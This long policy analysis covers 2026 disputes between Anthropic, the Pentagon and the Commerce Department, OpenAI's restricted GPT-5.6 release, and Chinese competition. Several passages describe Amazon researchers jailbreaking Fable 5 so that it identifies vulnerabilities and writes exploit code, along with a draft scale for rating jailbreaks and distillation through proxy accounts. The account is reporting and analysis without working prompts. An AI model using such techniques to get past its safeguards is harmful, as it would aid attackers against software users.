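Classified systems took longer. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on them, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The 180 days ran out at the start of September. On 11 September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the move was still unfinished. Later that month, about seven months after the replacement began, the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven, the Palantir system commanders use to plan strikes.

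Anthropic had much less bargaining power than one would expect of a supplier that the Pentagon needed for seven months, during a war. It had no technical means to switch off the models the Pentagon had installed, so the military could keep using them while it looked for replacements. Trump had also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. Amodei had offered to help with the move even before that threat, which gave up whatever Anthropic might have gained by making the move difficult.

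Maven also shows that Claude was less indispensable than its early lead on classified systems implied. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in a court filing made public in June that a government version of Grok had worked inside Maven during the strikes on Iran. The system had supported attacks on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Stanley's account doesn't establish that Grok was as good as Claude, but the Pentagon evidently thought it good enough to use in combat.

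### What Anthropic could afford to refuse

Anthropic could easily give up the contract, which was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. That was about 0.6% of the 2026 revenue Anthropic was expecting when the dispute broke out, and little more than 0.1% of its annualised revenue by late November. In June, five months before Anthropic listed its shares, Bloomberg described it as a $965 billion company.

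The label was a much bigger threat. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would have been twenty times the contract's yearly value and 11% of the revenue Anthropic had expected. Anthropic had an obvious reason to give the court a high number, but the government offered no evidence against it, and the first reactions from customers suggested that the danger was real.

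More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the label meant for them. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. The venture capital firm 1789 Capital, which is associated with Donald Trump Jr., had already abandoned an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars because of the dispute. In the month before the injunction, the contractors described in the court record were reviewing their use of Claude, and many were looking for ways to end it, although Understanding AI had warned that some contractors might rather give up Pentagon work than Claude.

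The injunction then stopped most of the damage. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic could not be suffering much, since its valuation had gone up and its federal contracts had not yet ended. Lin replied that the company was doing well because she had blocked the measures. Anthropic's growth in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that it could have survived the full boycott, which was in force for less than four weeks. If Google and other suppliers of computing power had obeyed Hegseth's post literally, Anthropic might have had trouble running Claude for anyone.

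Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because its commercial revenue made the contract unimportant and a court protected that revenue from retaliation. The revenue came from its market position, but the court's protection was based on the Constitution and the limits Congress had put on Hegseth's powers. A much smaller company could have invoked both if it had the money for lawyers and survived until the first ruling.

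### Two readings of the dispute

Hegseth said Anthropic was trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. The America First Policy Institute made a more careful version of the argument in the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. It argued that officials who answer to the president and the public should make decisions about war, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

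The best evidence for this view is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the restrictions. No military would want to call a supplier in the middle of an operation. It is also reasonable to ask why Amodei, whom nobody elected, should decide which lawful uses of AI are acceptable in war. But the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for nearly two years while praising Claude, and Anthropic's veto was weak because the Pentagon could avoid it by buying from someone else.

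The opposing view is that the government punished a supplier for criticising it in public. The order of events supports this. Lin found no mention of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk until the negotiations had become public, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's statement. In his announcement, Hegseth complained of Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", which would be unusual grounds in a security assessment. Government lawyers answered that the department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately. That is possible, since officials had spent three months trying to reverse the refusal.

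Both views can be right about different measures. The Pentagon's wish for suppliers without conditions explains why it stopped buying Claude, but punishment explains much better why Hegseth told contractors to end dealings with Anthropic that had no connection to the military. Lin made the same distinction, and accepted that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI supplier it liked.

Other companies worried more about the precedent than about Anthropic. The trade association CCIA objected in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widened the meaning of "supply chain risk" and left contractors less certain of where they stood. Anthropic's petition for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), describes the result as "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. CCIA's president,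 Matt Schruers, had also made a version of the competitiveness argument in April. AP quoted his warning that the dispute was creating uncertainty while American companies were competing with foreign ones for the lead in AI, but the September majority sided with the Pentagon.

### Who gave way

Neither side gave way on the final demand, though Anthropic had conceded most of its restrictions before the dispute became public. Hegseth kept his rule that every AI contract must allow any lawful use. He also showed other labs what could happen if they refused, which may matter more to the Pentagon than access to Claude.

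Anthropic was independent enough to refuse to sign, but it lacked the political leverage to make the Pentagon accept the two restrictions rather than lose Claude. A retailer with the same revenue would have been just as free to turn down $100 million a year. Anthropic's technical position meant the transition was seven months long, when replacing a more ordinary product might have taken weeks, but the company got nothing in return for the extra time.

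The labs might have had more leverage if they had acted together. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on the same two restrictions as Anthropic, Hegseth would have had to accept them, use a weaker model or try to compel one of the companies. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, but their employers kept supplying the Pentagon. American labs' joint dominance did not help Anthropic because its competitors had more to gain by taking its place.

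Katsas's reasoning also makes it risky for a lab to become hard to replace. He was concerned that the military would depend on future versions of Claude and that Anthropic would control what those versions would do. That amounts to bargaining leverage, and in his opinion it was a lawful reason to remove the supplier. If the ruling stands, officials will have a legal argument for removing a lab that the Pentagon depends on and that openly sets conditions. A lab could avoid giving them that argument by keeping quiet about its conditions.

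The best evidence that technical leadership still mattered came in April, while both lawsuits were under way. Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity capabilities, and offered it to selected partners for defensive work. Within ten days, Amodei was discussing "opportunities for collaboration" with senior White House officials, and the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using the model. Seven weeks earlier, the same administration had said that it did not need or want Anthropic's technology. But Anthropic was offering national security customers free help, and there is no sign that it won a concession on the blacklisting in return. In June, the government put Anthropic's models under an export order.

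## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, asking AI labs to show the government their most capable models before other outsiders received them. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". A lab can then give the government access to such a model "for a period of up to 30 days" before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The lab and the government together choose these partners, which are organisations that get the model early, for instance to protect critical infrastructure. The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, so the public may have to wait longer.

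All of this is voluntary, and Section 3(c) bars officials from treating the scheme as a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Some labs were already cooperating. According to EY, CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, announced agreements with several developers on 5 May for access to their models before release.

The industry had some influence on the terms. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Trump backed away from signing an earlier version in May. Stocktwits' *Trump Signs Executive Order For Early Government Access To Advanced AI Models* cites a Politico report that this version gave the government 90 days and that industry officials had asked for 14. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey of the lobbying firm, a former counsel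 to Vice President JD Vance, called the change to 30 days "a minor win for the tech industry." He thought the rest of the order had changed little from the drafts and that the industry still feared a voluntary system would become mandatory.

The clause against licensing probably helped the labs more than the shorter wait did, but they were not solely responsible for it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Trump's adviser David Sacks secured it because he thought licensing would lead to regulatory capture by the biggest labs. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department still imposed a licence requirement on one of those labs.

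### Anthropic switches off two models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. It offered Fable 5 to everyone, with smaller AI systems called classifiers that detect and block requests for help with hacking. American and British officials helped test these safeguards before the launch.

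At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company now needed a licence to give either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*.

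The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. Its older models stayed available.

An administration official told Axios that before issuing the order, the government had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), quotes a similar account from Sacks, who said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix a weakness or withdraw the model and Anthropic had refused. If these accounts are right, Anthropic could refuse a government request but could not resist a legal order.

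### The law behind the letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can issue under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use one to privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation would need. BIS has sent these letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, typically about particular customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains.

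The letter to Anthropic required a licence for all foreigners, regardless of their country or whether they worked in military intelligence. Yet the regulation Lutnick relied on concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, calls this mismatch odd.

Lutnick was also trying to control the use of a model. Export law had previously dealt with transfers of technology, and *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) calls extending it to mere use unprecedented. The Biden administration had written a rule covering model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but Trump's officials rescinded it in May 2025.

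Whether the law reaches that far depends on what counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Someone who obtains a model's weights has clearly received the technology, but a Fable 5 user sends questions and gets answers without ever seeing the weights or the code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology alone isn't a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

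The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a lab trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese labs do this to Claude. If they can extract a model's abilities by asking it enough questions, then access to its answers is something like access to the technology. Harvard Law Review responds that the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs, even though an engineer can, with difficulty, work backwards from one to its source code.

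Rozenshtein suggested another possible legal basis for the order. A model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a tool for cyberattacks. That could justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify blocking every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work. Rozenshtein also pointed out that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members didn't think existing law already covered it. Even so, he found the order's legal basis more plausible than that of the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk label.

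Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also had doubts, and on 18 June they sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the statute, and whether other models, including open-weight ones, could do the same things as Fable 5. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said at a House hearing in July that other agencies had not reviewed Commerce's letter and did not need to.

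Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which made the case much less urgent. Anthropic had sued the Pentagon within days of receiving notice of the label, but this time it sent its engineers to Washington to negotiate.

### The security reason

Lutnick's letter contained little explanation. He wrote that the models posed an unacceptable risk of use by the military intelligence of countries that, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, included China and Russia. He did not mention cybersecurity, which officials talked about when reporters asked. One told Axios that the administration was alarmed because another company had found a way to jailbreak Mythos, or get around its safeguards.

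The other company was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Its researchers had used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm this at the hearing, and said of the decision, "It wasn't based on a phone call." Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyberweapon operable.

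Anthropic replied on the evening of the letter with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known. Anthropic argued that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

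Anthropic gave more detail on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In its tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and its own older Claude Opus 4.8 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in making the problem look small, but it named the models, so Amazon and the government could check the claim. The Kimi result matters most, because Chinese intelligence would not need Fable 5 for help that a Chinese model already gave.

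The government had a better case than the one it made. Researchers had got past part of the model's safeguards within three days of the launch, and without those safeguards the model was, by Anthropic's own account, better at hacking than all but the most skilled human experts. An official could reasonably have worried that a worse jailbreak would follow. Anthropic had also encouraged this fear. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who wrote that "if you describe your product as a munition in every press release", a government will eventually believe you. This concern justifies a pause while engineers investigate, but it doesn't explain why an export control should treat a trusted user in London as more dangerous than an untrusted one in Texas.

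Others thought the administration was punishing Anthropic again. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for Trump, could not tell whether it was a legal attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". Two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI to hold back a model, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. However, OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received a licence requirement after its own.

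### What each side gave

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 listed American companies and federal agencies. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

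In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious use to the government, and work with the government on release protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports these terms from Lutnick's letter. Lutnick added that Commerce could bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

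Anthropic's public version was longer. The company promised designated agencies early access to any model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the model's safeguards. It said its staff would work beside the government's testers. It also promised to notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks, to show them its reports on malicious users before publication, and to provide research teams and computing power for joint work.

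Some of this required little change from Anthropic, which had been working with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. Officials had also been involved in testing Fable 5. The new part was a commitment about future models, which Anthropic made under the threat of another shutdown.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so the settlement burdens paying customers too. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is awkward for the government because Kessler had named CAISI as the body that assesses such risks for the Commerce Department.

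The last piece was a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

- *Capability gain:* how much further the jailbreak takes a user than existing tools, including weaker models.
- *Breadth:* how many different kinds of attack the same technique helps with.
- *Ease of weaponisation:* how much skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
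- *Discoverability:* how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique.

If Anthropic's test results are right, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same work, and probably on the second, since it unlocked only one kind of task. The scale would help the industry and governments, as Anthropic said, but it would also protect Anthropic, because a government that adopted it would have trouble justifying another letter like the June one on similar evidence.

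In *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane described the outcome as a truce. Anthropic got its products back, and the government got commitments while still claiming the power it had used.

### Why the government withdrew the controls

The official explanation is that Anthropic fixed the problem. The timing and the order in which the models returned are consistent with that. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it came back first because officials had approved its users one by one. Fable 5 did not return until the new classifier was ready. An administration worried about unknown people getting past the filters would have restored access in roughly this order.

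But the fix doesn't fully explain the change. If the original jailbreak gave nobody a new ability, blocking it did little to make the world safer, and nothing in the settlement guaranteed that Fable 5 would resist the next one. The commitments about future models may have mattered more. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Lutnick cited them as the basis for lifting the controls. Commerce may have ended the restrictions simply because it had got what it wanted.

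Customers and security specialists were pushing for the same result. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was hindering defensive work. Losing the models also weakened allied governments' cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch". However, the first list of organisations given access contained only American ones, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners on 30 June, which suggests that allies did not force the reversal.

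The ban's effect on foreign staff explains the government's first step better than its second. As Rozenshtein warned, a ban that covered Anthropic's non-citizen researchers could keep the people best able to fix the safeguards away from the model. Over time, it would also have made it harder for every American lab to hire abroad. The government corrected this on 26 June by exempting Anthropic's foreign employees. It could have stopped there and kept Fable 5 away from everyone else.

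Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public explains the company's behaviour better than it explains the government's. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a listing at the start of June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, argues that open hostility with the administration or the risk of another shutdown could have obstructed the sale. Few investors would want to buy a company whose newest product the government could remove on a Friday evening. The planned sale therefore gave Anthropic a strong reason to settle quickly and to promise more than it thought the jailbreak warranted, but if anything it gave Lutnick a reason to hold out for more.

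It also seems unlikely that pressure forced the government to lift the ban. On the day of the letter, an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which could happen "in the next few weeks". Officials therefore expected a short ban from the start, and it lasted 18 days, close to that estimate.

The harm a longer ban would do probably limited how long the government kept it in place, though. Washington wanted Mythos for its own defences, and a prolonged shutdown could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. Anthropic's market position mattered here, because a ban on a mediocre model would have upset few customers and could have lasted indefinitely. But a mediocre model would not have alarmed the government in the first place, so being at the frontier both made Anthropic a target and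 made the ban harder to sustain.

### OpenAI accepts limits on GPT-5.6

On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, news broke that the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the American government had asked a lab to limit a model before launch.

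OpenAI agreed to the restrictions, but they went further than it had expected. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and thought it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer or to start with only around 20 companies. In a memo to staff quoted by Quartz (2026), Altman also wrote that the government was approving access customer by customer. While complying, OpenAI objected publicly in a blog post, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, that government control over access should not become "the long-term default".

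| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's first step | Asked Anthropic to pause the release; Anthropic refused | Asked OpenAI to limit the release; OpenAI agreed |
| Legal force | Licence requirement with penalties | None |
| Who had access during the restriction | Nobody for two weeks, then more than 100 American organisations (Mythos 5 only) | About 20 approved companies at first |
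| Time until general release | 19 days after the shutdown | 13 days after the limited preview began |

OpenAI's customers waited almost as long as Anthropic's, but OpenAI did not have to withdraw a product that people were already using, and nobody threatened it with prosecution in a published letter. The comparison gives a lab more reason to agree to the next request than to refuse it.

On 7 July a source told Axios, in another *Scoop* (2026), that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch after more testing by CAISI. OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. A White House official denied that the administration had approved the launch. "No such permission is required or granted", the official said, citing the clause against licensing in Trump's June order. The official said release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

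The White House statement seems accurate as a description of the law. No statute obliged OpenAI to wait, and OpenAI itself called its participation voluntary. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cites a source who said that Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. OpenAI could also see that the government had already imposed an export order on Anthropic's models.

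Kessler was more candid about this than the White House. At the July hearing, a congressman asked how the government could make the next lab come forward if the scheme was voluntary. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. The order forbids compulsory licensing, but after that answer a lab would be unwise to ignore it. The threat works even if the courts would eventually reject it, because a lab can lose weeks of sales on a new model before a judge rules.

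The government also gained some control over which companies receive new models first. A bank or a software firm benefits from having a better model than its competitors for two weeks, and from the chance to find its own security flaws before attackers can use the same model. In both cases, officials chose or approved these early users without published criteria.

### Gold Eagle and the secret framework

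Trump's June order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days. The administration announced it in late July as Gold Eagle. It coordinates the search for flaws so that organisations don't duplicate each other's scans, and helps decide which flaws to patch first. It is housed in the Treasury Department and was already operating when announced, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Companies choose whether to take part, and K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes that Gold Eagle is separate from the scheme for reviewing models.

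A senior White House official told reporters that Gold Eagle would use frontier models, including Mythos, to find vulnerabilities, CyberScoop reports. The Pentagon supports the project, and Hegseth praised it as "the vanguard of America's cyber defense" in the White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), although it would rely partly on Anthropic, a supplier he had banned from his own department. On 3 September the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). So the government needed Anthropic's technology, or at least wanted it, but the Pentagon still did not let the company back in.

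The administration finished the voluntary framework for reviewing models by its deadline at the start of August but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the June order requires secrecy for the tests and for the threshold at which a model is covered, but not for the framework. On 4 August officials went through a draft with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House planned to share the details only with a select group of potential participants.

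Keeping the review framework secret gives the big labs an advantage over smaller ones, because the big labs know what the government will ask for and can plan a launch around it, while a start-up has to guess. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, says that developers of open-source models were largely left to guess too. A coalition of groups from the left and the right has asked the White House to publish the framework. Sacks had opposed licensing because he feared it would favour the biggest companies, and an unpublished voluntary scheme may do the same with less public scrutiny.

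OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, in a similar way in September. Organisations in its own Daybreak Access programme got the model first, and OpenAI planned to open it to paying customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety tests after deciding that the model might be able to attack well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Anthropic had restricted its first Mythos model in April for similar reasons, before any government order, so a staged release is not proof of government pressure. Because the framework is secret, outsiders have no good way to tell whether a lab is acting out of its own caution or at official request.

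CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. *Architecture Without an Architect?* noted that government testing before release remained voluntary in October. Kessler has said he expects more rules on frontier releases. Until those rules are in place, a lab that refuses a request from Washington risks receiving a letter like the one sent to Anthropic.

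## Whether the threat of Chinese models strengthens American labs

According to the displacement argument, restricting American labs will drive their customers to foreign, mostly Chinese, models. This works much like the mechanism Lindblom described, except that officials fear losing customers to China instead of losing investment. The labs don't have to threaten anyone, because their customers would leave on their own.

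The argument has three steps. A restriction makes American models worse, more expensive or slower to arrive. Some customers then switch to Chinese models, which the restriction does not cover. The United States loses more when they leave than it gains from the restriction. Few people deny that some customers would leave, so the disagreement is about how many would leave and how much each one is worth.

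### Testing the argument

A restriction is worth its cost only if its benefit exceeds the extra market share lost because of it, times the value of that share:

*B* > (*s*₁ − *s*₀) × *V*

Here *B* is the benefit, *s*₀ is the foreign share of the market without the restriction, *s*₁ is the foreign share with it, and *V* is the value of the whole market.

Suppose a safety rule has a benefit of 10 and the market is worth 100. If the rule raises the foreign share from 10% to 30%, it costs 20, so the labs' argument holds. If it raises the foreign share from 30% to 35%, it costs only 5, so the argument fails, even though foreign models end up with a larger share than in the first case. The rule's cost equals its benefit when it shifts ten percentage points of the market to foreign models.

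A rule that adds even a small burden to American labs can push many customers to Chinese models when those models are nearly as good, because more customers are then close to switching. People who warn about China usually cite either this closeness or how popular Chinese models already are. Popularity is the wrong measure of the rule's effect, because it includes customers who would have chosen a Chinese model anyway.

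The value of a lost customer also differs between the labs and the country. Suppose the customers in the first example move to Moonshot's Kimi K3 but run it on an American cloud service, which pays Moonshot 30% of what it earns from the model, reportedly the most Moonshot has asked for. The American labs lose 20, but only 6 leaves the country, so a rule with a benefit of 10 is worth having. But if Chinese models inside American software could do security damage far beyond their price, *V* is much larger than the labs' revenue.

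### From DeepSeek to "how you lose the AI race"

The argument predates any serious Chinese competitor to ChatGPT. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, says that the industry has cited an AI race with China since the mid-2010s. Companies used the argument to oppose a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability.

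On 13 March 2025, less than two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI responded to a White House request for ideas for an AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) wrote that R1 was at best on par with several American models, but that it showed America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". The company applied this argument to several policies. It said state AI laws would help China because they are easier to enforce against American companies. It also said that if Washington didn't move quickly to channel investment into data centres, the money would go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party. Fortune (2025) summed up the message as a warning that China would take the lead if OpenAI didn't get its way.

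OpenAI's boldest claim was that Chinese developers would train on copyrighted work whatever the law said, so if American companies lost the right to do the same, "the race for AI is effectively over". Copyright fits the displacement argument well in one respect, because the restriction would bind only American labs and would affect something every lab needs. But OpenAI did not estimate how much worse its models would be without the data, or how many customers would leave as a result. A licensing fee would cost the labs money without taking away any data.

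David Sacks, Trump's former "AI czar", became the argument's best-known advocate. While still in that job, he estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind and warned that overregulating American technology could hand China the lead, according to Zuhair's *Chinese AI Models Trail U.S. by Just 3 to 6 Months*. In June 2026, a week after Trump's executive order on model testing, he warned on television that an "FDA for AI" could make the United States lose the race. By then he thought the country was "only six to nine months ahead", as quoted in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. His estimate of the lead had grown but his advice had not changed, so he probably did not base that advice on the size of the gap.

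The most prominent use of the displacement argument in 2026 was partly an attack on a frontier lab. On 17 July, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Sacks wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he added, as quoted in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He also blamed "companies seeking regulatory capture", five weeks after Anthropic had proposed that the government be able to block models that fail safety tests. A few days later he attacked Anthropic by name for making the country "less competitive" and complained of "woke lobotomized models", according to Nusca's *What will the White House do about China's new open weight AI models?* (2026).

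Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, answered a similar post by Sacks in *An open letter to David Sacks*. Marcus agreed that China was closing the gap but denied that American regulation was the reason. The timing supports Marcus, because the federal government had hardly any binding rules on frontier models when Moonshot was building K3. The June testing scheme was voluntary, and the export order on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days.

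### What Kimi K3 changed

Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and can take in a million tokens at once, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Within a day it ranked first in front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The ranking is based on people comparing answers without knowing which model wrote them. Demand was so high that Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions. On 27 July it published the weights, after which neither Washington nor Moonshot could withdraw the model.

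How cheap K3 is depends on which model it is compared with. Axios put its cost at roughly 40% below that of the leading American models. But Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, pointed out in an interview (Froman, 2026, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*) that Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens, which is more than some versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models cost. He also noted that K3 is far too large for a laptop and has to run on advanced chips in the cloud. K3 is therefore a much better bargain for someone who would otherwise buy the best American model than for someone who was happy with a smaller one.

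American chip controls may also have helped make K3 freely available. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told *Scientific American* ("China's open AI strategy is changing the race") that publishing the weights lets a company like Moonshot spread its influence even without enough hardware to serve every user itself. If Moonshot had enough chips, it might prefer to keep the weights private and sell access, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

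The best evidence on why Americans choose Chinese models comes from a seven-month investigation by two House committees, which examined documents from three companies that use them. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributed adoption to cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and found that no American open-weight model matched the Chinese ones on price and performance. It did not list American regulation among the reasons. The committees' chairmen are hawks on China and had a strong incentive to blame American regulation if the companies had complained about it.

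Axios lists regulatory uncertainty, along with cost and control, among the reasons businesses are increasingly interested in open-weight models. This makes sense after the June export order. A Frankfurt bank that had built something on Fable 5, for example, had good reason to want a model that nobody could switch off. K3 was released fifteen days after Fable 5 became available again.

The displacement argument is therefore much stronger against some restrictions than others. Cutting off foreign customers without warning pushes them towards Chinese models. A test before release delays a lab by a few weeks, like the 13 days that GPT-5.6 spent in limited preview, and probably few customers changed supplier over that. Sacks cited K3 in opposing pre-release approval, where the argument is weaker.

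### The distillation accusations

Some officials instead attributed K3's success to copying American models and using restricted chips. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on Chinese labs that had built their models on "theft". *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that the next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable while avoiding detection. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had used servers in Thailand with Nvidia's GB300 chips, "likely to train its AI models". The United States bars the sale of those chips to Chinese firms (Stan, 2026, *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). At the end of July neither Moonshot nor Nvidia had publicly addressed the chip allegation, according to the commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi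 K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026).

A lab distils a competitor's model by sending it hundreds of thousands or millions of questions and training its own model on the answers. Labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. The American labs' terms of service forbid competitors from distilling their models, and the House committees say major Chinese developers got around this with proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

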